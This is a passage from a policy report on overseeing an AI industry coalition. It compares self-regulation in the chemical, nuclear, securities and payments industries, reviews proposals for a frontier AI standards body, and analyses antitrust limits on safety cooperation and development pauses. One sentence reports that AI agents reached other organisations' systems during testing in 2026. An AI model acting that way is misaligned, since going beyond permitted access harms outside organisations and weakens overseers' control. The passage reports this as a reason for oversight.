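- Amendments. The overseer hears about any change to the rules before it takes effect.

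Expulsion rules need a quick procedure for misuse and a slower one for lesser breaches, such as late paperwork. If the developer suspends a member immediately for misuse, the member should get the evidence within days and a hearing before people who didn't order the suspension. Neither the member nor a competitor that would gain from its removal should vote on the case. For lesser breaches, the member should first get a warning and time to correct the problem.

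The exit rules should also cover members that leave voluntarily. A departing member may know about flaws in other organisations' software that it hasn't reported, and it may have built tools around the model that would work with another one. The rules should require it to report the flaws, give up its access credentials, keep its logs for a fixed period and continue answering questions about what it did as a member. Otherwise a member could try to avoid an investigation by resigning on the day it began. If the coordinator leaves, it should first hand its records to a successor so that the overseer doesn't have to reconstruct the coalition's past decisions from the other members' files.

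## Choosing a supervisor for the coalition

Written rules do little unless somebody outside the coalition can act when members break them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking what any outside supervisor can do when it disagrees with the organisation it checks. At most AI developers, they say, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

Chemical, nuclear, securities and banking firms have each lived under a different kind of supervisor for decades, so there are results to compare.

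### Promises without penalties

American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association made participation a condition of membership and wrote codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for accidents. Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. No outsider checked the reports, and the programme had no explicit penalty for firms that ignored the codes.

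King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants owned by 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of those firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care. The data came from a public register of the toxic chemicals each plant reports releasing. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it is. Because large plants release more than small ones, King and Lenox estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, then tracked how far each plant was above or below that level.

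Members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members, though their emissions could still have fallen. For example, a member's emissions might have fallen from 100 to 80 while those of similar plants outside the programme fell from 100 to 70.

Membership in the association was voluntary, and members tended to be larger and more polluting than other firms, so the slower progress might reflect who joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. The Responsible Care name may have protected members from public pressure that would otherwise have made them improve.

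The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) covers almost 3,000 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas a slow release mostly harms the neighbours. Voluntary rules for an AI coalition may likewise work much better against failures that hurt the members than against harm to outsiders. But the two studies cover different years, and from the mid-2000s the association required members to get independent certification, so the accident result partly reflects a stricter programme.

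Some evidence suggests that outside certification helps. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 American facilities, some of which had adopted ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires outside audits but doesn't make the results public. The certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others.

It matters who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with several hundred industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to recheck some readings.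 Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show which mattered most.

AI developers are about to start with a system closer to Gujarat's old one. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to hire its own external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place a month later. A shared fund that assigns the auditors would be a cheap improvement.

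### Inspection by peers

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also gets its money and many of its inspectors from the companies it checks, but those companies have much more reason to listen to it. American electricity companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and its members include every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at a site, watches people work and rates the plant from 1 to 5.

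*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why this worked. The companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so each had a stake in how the others behaved. The inspectors knew how to run a reactor, which made their criticism hard to dismiss. Once a year the chief executives met privately and saw one another's ratings, and none wanted the lowest rating in front of their peers. A poor rating could also cost a company money, since the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums.

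Rees doesn't think peer pressure was enough, however. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees calls the commission the "gorilla in the closet". INPO could usually get its way quietly because everyone knew the commission could do something worse.

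American reactors ran at about 56 per cent of their capacity in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own oversight body, probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no outsiders to compare them with, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years.

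INPO keeps its plant reports secret so that staff will speak frankly about mistakes, but this means that people who live near a reactor can't find out its rating. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the commission for INPO safety reports that it held. In 1992 a federal appeals court decided that the commission could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally publish them. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell when the inspectors have failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, and neither INPO nor the commission had noticed.

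According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Elon Musk has proposed a similar kind of peer inspection for AI, in which competing developers would test one another's models before release. The testers would certainly have the expertise, but they would work for companies competing for the same customers as the developer being tested. They might exaggerate a fault or copy a good idea, and the developer would have every reason to show them as little as possible. Most American electricity companies in the 1980s had a monopoly in their own region, so they lost no business by teaching another company to run its reactor better. Peer inspection is therefore more promising among a coalition's non-competing members, such as hospitals in different regions.

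### A private regulator under a public one

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. It can also bar individuals from the industry. Its members fund it through fees.

Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises closely. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can change them, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its officers. Public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that this arrangement can still fail through "composition drift", in which the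 public members acquire conflicts of interest.

FINRA publishes much more than INPO does. Anybody can look up a broker's disciplinary record in its free database, BrokerCheck, which has let outsiders measure how well the system works. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined the records of about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but many found work at another firm, and past offenders were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who had persuaded an arbitrator to erase a complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct.

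These results reflect badly on FINRA, though they don't show what would have happened without it. But an industry that publishes its failures can at least debate them, and nobody could do an equivalent study of INPO. FINRA has since tightened its rules on erasing complaints.

FINRA's worst failure involved the limits of its authority. Allen Stanford ran a fraud of about $7 billion by selling certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that at least five sources had told its staff between 2003 and 2005 that the certificates might be fraudulent. Staff doubted that the certificates were securities, and therefore that FINRA had authority over them. An AI supervisor with authority over "models" could make the same mistake when it receives a warning about how a member used one.

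A private regulator's power to exclude a firm also has legal limits. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. If Congress made a private AI body's approval compulsory, the body would probably need a public agency above it for legal as well as political reasons.

### Central banks and a shared network

Swift's overseers, led by the National Bank of Belgium, are all public bodies, unlike INPO and FINRA. They pay for the oversight themselves and have set five expectations, covering risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users. In 2012 international standard-setters adopted much the same list for other companies that payment and settlement systems critically depend on.

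The overseers still seem to rely on moral suasion rather than formal powers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act gave financial supervisors direct powers over the most important technology suppliers, but it exempts suppliers already under this kind of central bank oversight, which fits Swift. Governments can still give Swift binding orders through ordinary legislation. EU sanctions law required it to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012 and seven Russian banks in March 2022. The overseers' recommendations are formally voluntary, but Swift knows that legislators could replace them with stricter rules.

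Persuasion has worked reasonably well for keeping the network running, which both Swift and the central banks want. It has done less for other interests. In 2006 newspapers revealed that Swift had been giving the US Treasury data on international payments since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The overseers had known since 2002, but said that the matter lay outside their task of protecting financial stability and that professional secrecy prevented them from telling anyone. Belgium's privacy commission concluded that Swift had broken data protection law.

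A theft in February 2016 exposed a different gap. Hackers got into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent Swift messages asking the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer nearly $1 billion, and about $81 million disappeared. Swift's overseers watched its own network most closely, but the hackers had not broken into that network. Swift then wrote security rules for its users. Each user must declare every year whether it complies, and since 2021 the declaration has required an independent assessment. Swift can report users that don't comply to their supervisors.

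| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | FINRA | Swift's overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Write codes | Inspect and rate plants | Write rules, examine firms and discipline them | Obtain information and make recommendations |
| Funding | Member firms | Member firms | Member firms | Central banks |
| Sanctions | None explicit | Embarrassment, dearer insurance and a federal regulator that can close a plant | Fines, suspensions and bans, with appeal to the SEC | Persuasion, with legislators in the background |
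| Publicity | Little about individual firms | Reports are secret | Public disciplinary records | General accounts of the work |
| Results | More pollution than at similar plants, on the best estimate | Large improvement, but no comparison group | Many repeat offenders, no comparison group | Reliable network, but weak on privacy and users' security |

The four are hard to rank because the evidence on them is of different kinds. Only Responsible Care has been studied with a proper comparison group, and it did badly. The bodies with a better reputation all have the backing of a public authority.

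### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and was then its chief executive, proposed an American standards body for AI in July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, named FINRA as a model and said that the money would probably have to come mostly from industry. The body would work as follows:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks and sets the scores at which a model counts as "frontier-class".
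2. Developers of such models give it access up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
3. It tests the models, with federal agencies and national laboratories, for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and for signs of deception.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can offer it in the United States.
5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical vulnerability.

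The U.S.-led AI watchdog proposed by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. It would eventually write tests of its own, which developers wouldn't see in advance. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis wanted its board to have an independent majority and hoped it would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He called the government's improvised shutdown of Anthropic's models in June "a bit of a wake-up call".

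TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI quickly backed the plan in public, and that Musk called it a good starting point. But industry leaders disagreed about who should have final authority. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that, like the aviation regulator, could block a release from its first day, while OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers an international forum that certifies countries and companies.

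The FINRA comparison makes the voluntary first stage look somewhat stronger than it is. FINRA's predecessor registered with the SEC in 1939 under a 1938 law, so it had a public supervisor from the start. Brokers could stay out until 1983, but members could deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, which made staying out expensive. Hassabis instead relies on prestige to attract developers until the tests become compulsory.

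Suppose that a 30-day review costs a developer $200 million in delayed sales. Skipping it would be easy to detect because the release is public. But if the body can only criticise, the developer loses by skipping the review only if the criticism costs more than $200 million. If a regulator can keep an unreviewed model off the market for 90 days, the developer risks about $600 million to save $200 million. The threat can be enough even if the regulator rarely uses it, as with INPO.

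### The plan without government supervision

The White House considered a body of this kind. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis published that officials were reviewing a proposal developed with the Treasury Secretary's involvement. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese news account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

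On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

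In early December 2026 the authority was still a plan, and none of the three companies had announced its launch. Some of the confusion probably comes from the White House accord, which is already in operation. Its signatories met officials on December 3 and agreed on dates for their auditors and board committees. But the accord consists of promises by individual companies to the government and doesn't create the authority.

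According to 李, the authority would:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release
- set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents
- work out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors
- decide which models need evaluation

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some in the group think the center has too few resources. Membership was also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though they could be included later if they developed a sufficiently capable model.

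The choice of leaders will strongly indicate how independent the authority is. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it, while 李 says nobody had yet formally approached some of the candidates. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well, but METR would presumably want the authority's certificate and OpenAI would be subject to its standards, so each adviser would have to stay out of some of the authority's most important decisions.

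### Supporters and critics

There is a decent case for starting without the government. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older control mechanisms, from referees to emergency stops, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They note that banking supervision also began by agreement and became law later. The authority could have common definitions and trained auditors ready by the time Congress acts, which may not be soon. Tam, in *United States*, counts several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports or a way to shut down dangerous systems, none of which had become law by late November.

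Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, doubts that voluntary standards achieve much. According to TechCentral, he argues that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. He also worries that a process limited to the companies would let governments appear to be acting. Responsible Care is good evidence for both concerns.

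Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He wants guardrails but objects to his competitors writing them. His objection is serious because the authority can define what counts as a frontier model. A low threshold could burden smaller rivals with tests designed for much larger companies, while a high one could exempt a founding member's own cheaper models. Competition law is a separate problem, and a court might not accept safety as an excuse.

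Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has opposed a common body from the start. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's position is that each firm should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Fladgate reports Zuckerberg's argument that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. The chemical industry's record partly supports him, since firms do seem to prevent accidents that would hurt them, but their record on harm to other people is much less encouraging.

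Meta accepts some outside checks but objects to a shared supervisor. It signed the White House accord, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes Zuckerberg speaking at the White House about layers of audits and the need for public confidence. Meta's objection matters to an overseer because if six companies use six auditors and six sets of standards, their results will be hard to compare.

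Other critics want a public body to write the standards. The Council on Foreign Relations compares developers that pay for their own evaluation with banks that paid for credit ratings on their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis. It would spend AI companies' money on shared testing equipment and keep it out of defining "safe" and "tested". ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal regulator whose standards could never fall below a level already set, with an emergency power to intervene and quick court review. Australia's government also plans a new regulator with significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman, but by mid-November it had not published a draft law or a starting date.

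### What the authority lacks

The three companies modelled the authority on FINRA, but the version reported in September is closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care program after it added outside certification. It would have common standards and approved auditors. Nobody has described any enforcement powers, and no equivalent of the SEC would approve its rules or hear appeals. A developer that disliked a finding could presumably leave.

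Its access to models would also depend on the developers' goodwill. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that evaluators now get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. A review up to 30 days before release may also come too late. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the serious incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents reached other organisations' systems, all happened during testing, before any customer had the models. A supervisor therefore also needs authority over internal use.

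The authority could become more like INPO without a new federal law if existing regulators used its findings. Tam notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits of developers from 2028, and the state could accept only auditors that meet the authority's standard. California's attorney general could treat a bad report as a reason to investigate. But the authority would have to give regulators its full reports, which may make companies less frank. INPO addressed this by letting the regulator read more than the public. Withholding details from the public seems tolerable when they would help an attacker, but the authority should publish each developer's overall result, the date and whether the developer fixed the problem.

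### Whether it would reach partners

The authority in Hassabis's plan would mostly not supervise a coalition's use of a model. The plan places duties on "Frontier Labs", meaning organisations with frontier models of their own, and would exempt models below the threshold. The list of functions reported in September also concerns developers. The authority would not cover a Glasswing partner such as JPMorganChase. It would cover Google for Google's own models, but not for what Google's staff did with Anthropic's.

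The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) mainly inspects the companies that run reactors, not the ones that design them, because many of the mistakes at Three Mile Island happened in the control room. Much of the risk from a model that can break into computers also depends on how its users run it, including which targets they choose, who has the passwords and whether anyone reads the logs.

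Developers control who gets in, but without independent oversight, as Biometric Update points out. Executives from the large AI companies helped launch a set of principles at Buckingham Palace on December 4 that goes a little further. Under these principles, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, so an overseer could cite them but not enforce them.

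Swift's response to the Bangladesh theft is probably the best model for extending oversight to partners. The authority could require developers to put the same security and reporting rules in every partner's contract, have an independent assessor check compliance each year, and report noncompliant partners to their industry's regulator. A bank's supervisor, for example, can discipline it in ways that neither Anthropic nor a standards body can. Reporting to regulators would also spare the developer from deciding alone whether to punish a large customer.

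Somebody would still have to coordinate the regulators. For a coalition like Glasswing, one public agency could take the lead, as the National Bank of Belgium does for Swift. The supervisors of banks, hospitals and power companies could work alongside it, and the authority could do technical inspections for them. The lead would naturally fall to an American agency, because Anthropic is an American company. But Glasswing also has members abroad, and TechCentral complains that Hassabis's framework gives African governments no voice in which models reach their markets. The central banks that oversee Swift faced a similar complaint from countries outside the G-10. In 2012 they set up a wider forum to share information about the oversight, with members such as China, India and South Africa, while the original group continued to run the oversight itself.

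## Keeping the cooperation within competition law

Competition authorities can already investigate an AI coalition under existing law. Its members may be rivals that meet in private, exchange information and help decide who gets a valuable tool. In April 2026, the month Project Glasswing began, the US Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said his team talked about information-sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

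### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but courts read it as covering only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering their benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Which test applies often decides the case. A restriction may escape automatic condemnation if a legitimate joint project reasonably needs it. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* defends this doctrine for competitors that swap products or buy supplies together.

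The EU's equivalent is Article 101 of its main treaty. It covers agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. EU law also treats some agreements as harmful by their nature and requires proof that others have harmful effects. But a company can in principle defend any of them by showing that consumers share the benefits, that the restriction goes no further than necessary and that enough competition remains.

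Exchanging information is one of two kinds of conduct that are especially risky for a coalition. Rivals that know one another's plans can stop competing without agreeing to, and a shared AI system can exchange that information for them. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two American appeals courts have recently decided claims about pricing software by asking whether it pooled competitors' private data.

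Another risk is a collective refusal to deal, or boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative could expel a shop without automatically breaking the law, unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete. A coalition with sole access to a much better model might meet that condition. Forming a joint company doesn't remove the risk. In 2010, the court held that American football teams were still acting together when they licensed their logos through a joint company.

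### Singh's case against Glasswing

Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, argued in April 2026 that Glasswing risked breaching Section 1. The argument has five premises:

1. The members of Glasswing act together, not independently.
2. They share technical data and best practices in private, and the Justice Department has said that exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price.
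3. Only members get the model, which could count as a collective refusal to deal.
4. Outsiders lose ground, because Google can secure its browser, and CrowdStrike can use the model, before smaller rivals can.
5. The security justification may be exaggerated. OpenAI once warned that its GPT-2 model might be too dangerous to release, and the large-scale harm never came.

The first premise is true in a weak sense, since every partner signed an agreement with Anthropic. But a supplier can generally choose its customers, and the Supreme Court has limited the automatic ban on boycotts to agreements between direct competitors. Separate contracts can still amount to such an agreement if each company signs because the others will. In 2000 an appeals court upheld a ruling against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers one by one to restrict sales to discount warehouses, with each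 agreeing on the understanding that its competitors would do the same.

Nothing public suggests that Glasswing's partners made this kind of bargain about whom to admit. The original confidentiality terms are more worrying. Anthropic says the partners wanted them, and if each partner promised to keep its findings inside the programme because the others had promised too, that looks like an agreement among them. Anthropic mostly fixed this in May by letting the partners share findings with outsiders. The clearest joint work between competitors is the scale for rating jailbreaks, since Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models. A common scale is probably lawful, but an agreement on how long each company would withhold a model after a bad score would be much riskier.

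The second premise depends mostly on what the companies exchange. American authorities have long encouraged companies to share technical information such as software flaws and ways to fix them. Sharing release dates or prices would be more likely to raise competition concerns. An overseer should also consider where shared information could end up, since Microsoft is a Glasswing partner and owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

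Singh's browser example now looks weak. Mozilla, whose Firefox competes with Google's Chrome, also had access, and Apple and Microsoft make browsers too. The security-company example is stronger. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could offer customers the benefit of a model that many smaller competitors couldn't get, and Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access suggests the benefit was substantial. A court would still want evidence that competition suffered, for instance that customers left the excluded firms.

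The model found many real flaws, so GPT-2 is a poor comparison, but a real danger isn't automatically a legal defence. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a 1978 case in which engineers had banned competitive bidding because they thought cheap work would be unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Anthropic has a better argument, which is that limited early access produced safer software sooner. That could justify keeping the model from the public for a time, but not keeping findings from a small bank that runs the same software. The argument also gets weaker as similar models become available.

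Singh was right that Glasswing deserved a legal review, but the argument that it is automatically illegal is weak. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and Anthropic would have a good chance of winning. A consortium in which rivals voted on one another's applications would be in a much worse legal position.

### Getting an official answer first

Singh suggests that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department considers only proposed conduct, so Anthropic could no longer get a letter for Glasswing's launch. It could still ask about a planned change to the access rules. Singh notes that a letter makes later enforcement much less likely but doesn't rule it out. A letter also doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

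The department can answer quickly when it chooses to. On March 24, 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for competition law, promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of getting the information they needed. Eleven days later, the department cleared five medical distributors to work with the government on supplying masks, gowns and other protective equipment. In July, it allowed six drug companies to share information about manufacturing antibody treatments, on the understanding that they wouldn't discuss prices. A similar letter for an AI coalition could let members share details of dangerous faults but not launch plans.

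The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. The comment period closed in May, and the agencies don't appear to have published a replacement by early December. One submission, as described by aicentral, proposed protecting research collaborations with a market share below 25 per cent. That might help small developers, but probably not a group of the three largest.

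Companies sharing security information have more legal protection. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the two agencies said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of technical threat information is unlikely to break competition law. A 2015 statute goes further and exempts the exchange of cyber threat information, including software vulnerabilities, but not the exchange of price information or boycotts. Congress made the statute temporary, so a coalition should check that it is still in force. Much of what Glasswing's partners told one another about flaws would probably qualify for the exemption.

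The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives what Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls partial protection. Members of a qualifying research venture that notify the agencies face only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Courts must also apply the rule of reason to the venture.

In the EU, companies have to assess their own agreements, using guidelines that the European Commission revised in 2023. The Commission can also give written guidance on a new question. In April 2020 it sent a similar letter to reassure a medicines association whose members wanted to prevent shortages in hospitals.

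| Tool | What the coalition gets | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| US business review letter | The Justice Department's current intentions | The request, the answer and normally the supporting documents, unless the company shows good reason to withhold some |
| US research venture notice | Lower damages and the rule of reason | The members' names and the venture's purpose |
| US guidelines | General principles that don't bind courts | The guidelines and comments on them, but nothing about a particular coalition |
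| EU guidance letter | The Commission's informal view | The letter, without business secrets |

An overseer trying to identify a coalition's members may learn more from a research venture notice than from guidelines, because members have to update the notice when the membership changes.

### The request for a waiver

On September 12, 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on developers to slow the improvement of their models until safety research could catch up. He wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. But according to Holland & Knight, the essay went beyond conversations and proposed checkpoints at which a model with a dangerous ability would have to pass agreed safety tests before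 its developer continued, as well as possible limits on computing power and on using AI to improve AI.

Aidan Gomez made his "cartel" charge the next day in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, arguing that a few dominant companies were using fear to escape competition rules. He offered two precedents. In 1975 American regulators gave three credit-rating agencies a special status without publishing how others could earn it, and 25 years later there were still only three. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption partly by arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for anyone to be allowed to sell or repair them. The carmakers' exemption is closer to what Amodei wanted, because they also sought it on safety grounds. Cohere competes with the companies it accuses, but Gomez is right that a waiver without open criteria could protect those companies from newcomers.

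FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made a similar point on September 15. Speaking for himself, he said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulations could keep rivals out while the exemption spared incumbents from competing.

The Justice Department was more welcoming but didn't offer a waiver. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said officials might update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance and that any leading developer could have a meeting. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, nobody had asked for one. But by October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

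OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no antitrust waiver to do so. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, agrees that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

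OpenAI and Anthropic are both right, because they are largely talking about different things. Rivals can already warn each other about a dangerous fault. A promise to stop developing new models until a competitor catches up on safety is harder to defend, because it limits output. Felstead considers having each developer sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. That is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Verification and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but would also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that an agreement existed.

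The same distinction matters for a coalition's stopping rules. Twelve members that vote to switch off a system they run together are managing a joint project. If they also agree to suspend their own competing products, they are restricting competition outside that project, and a safety justification may not make the agreement lawful.

Four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the other executives' support as acceptance, and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They present no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Public support for the same idea is weak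 evidence of a binding commitment, but the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such statements.

In a second essay on November 30, Amodei asked for legislation that would bar developers from using a new frontier model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days. Legislation is legally safer than a pact because, as Felstead explains, companies that obey a binding law aren't conspiring. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, according to the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. By early December, neither Congress nor the agencies had announced a waiver. The Justice Department's newest guidance, reported on December 4 in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), mainly restates companies' existing duties.

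### How competition law affects disclosure

Competition authorities can force companies to reveal information that other overseers can only request. The Justice Department can demand documents, written answers and testimony before it decides whether to sue. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information about their partnerships, and a year later it published a staff report on the investors' rights to be consulted, share revenue and exercise some control. An overseer could put much of this into a decision map. But the underlying documents usually stay confidential, so a safety regulator may have to get its own copies.

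Authorities also reward the first cartel member that confesses. This reverses the volunteer's dilemma, because each member wants to report before the others do. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement. The carmakers had begun with legitimate technical meetings, so an overseer of an AI coalition should ask whether members have agreed on a maximum level of safety as well as a minimum. The reward covers only illegal agreements, so a member that reports an ordinary fault in a model gets no such protection.

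Fear of competition law can also make coalition members share too little. The Commission fined several companies €260 million in 2020 for coordinating how they bought ethylene, a raw material for plastics, and by mid-2026 sellers were reportedly claiming more than €10 billion in damages. Given such figures, a cautious lawyer may tell a member to say nothing to a rival, even about a fault that is causing attacks on other people's computers. Felstead notes that this fear can stop safety work that a court would have allowed. Some members will also use competition law as an excuse, so an overseer who hears "our lawyers won't let us" should ask exactly which information they can't share, and with whom.

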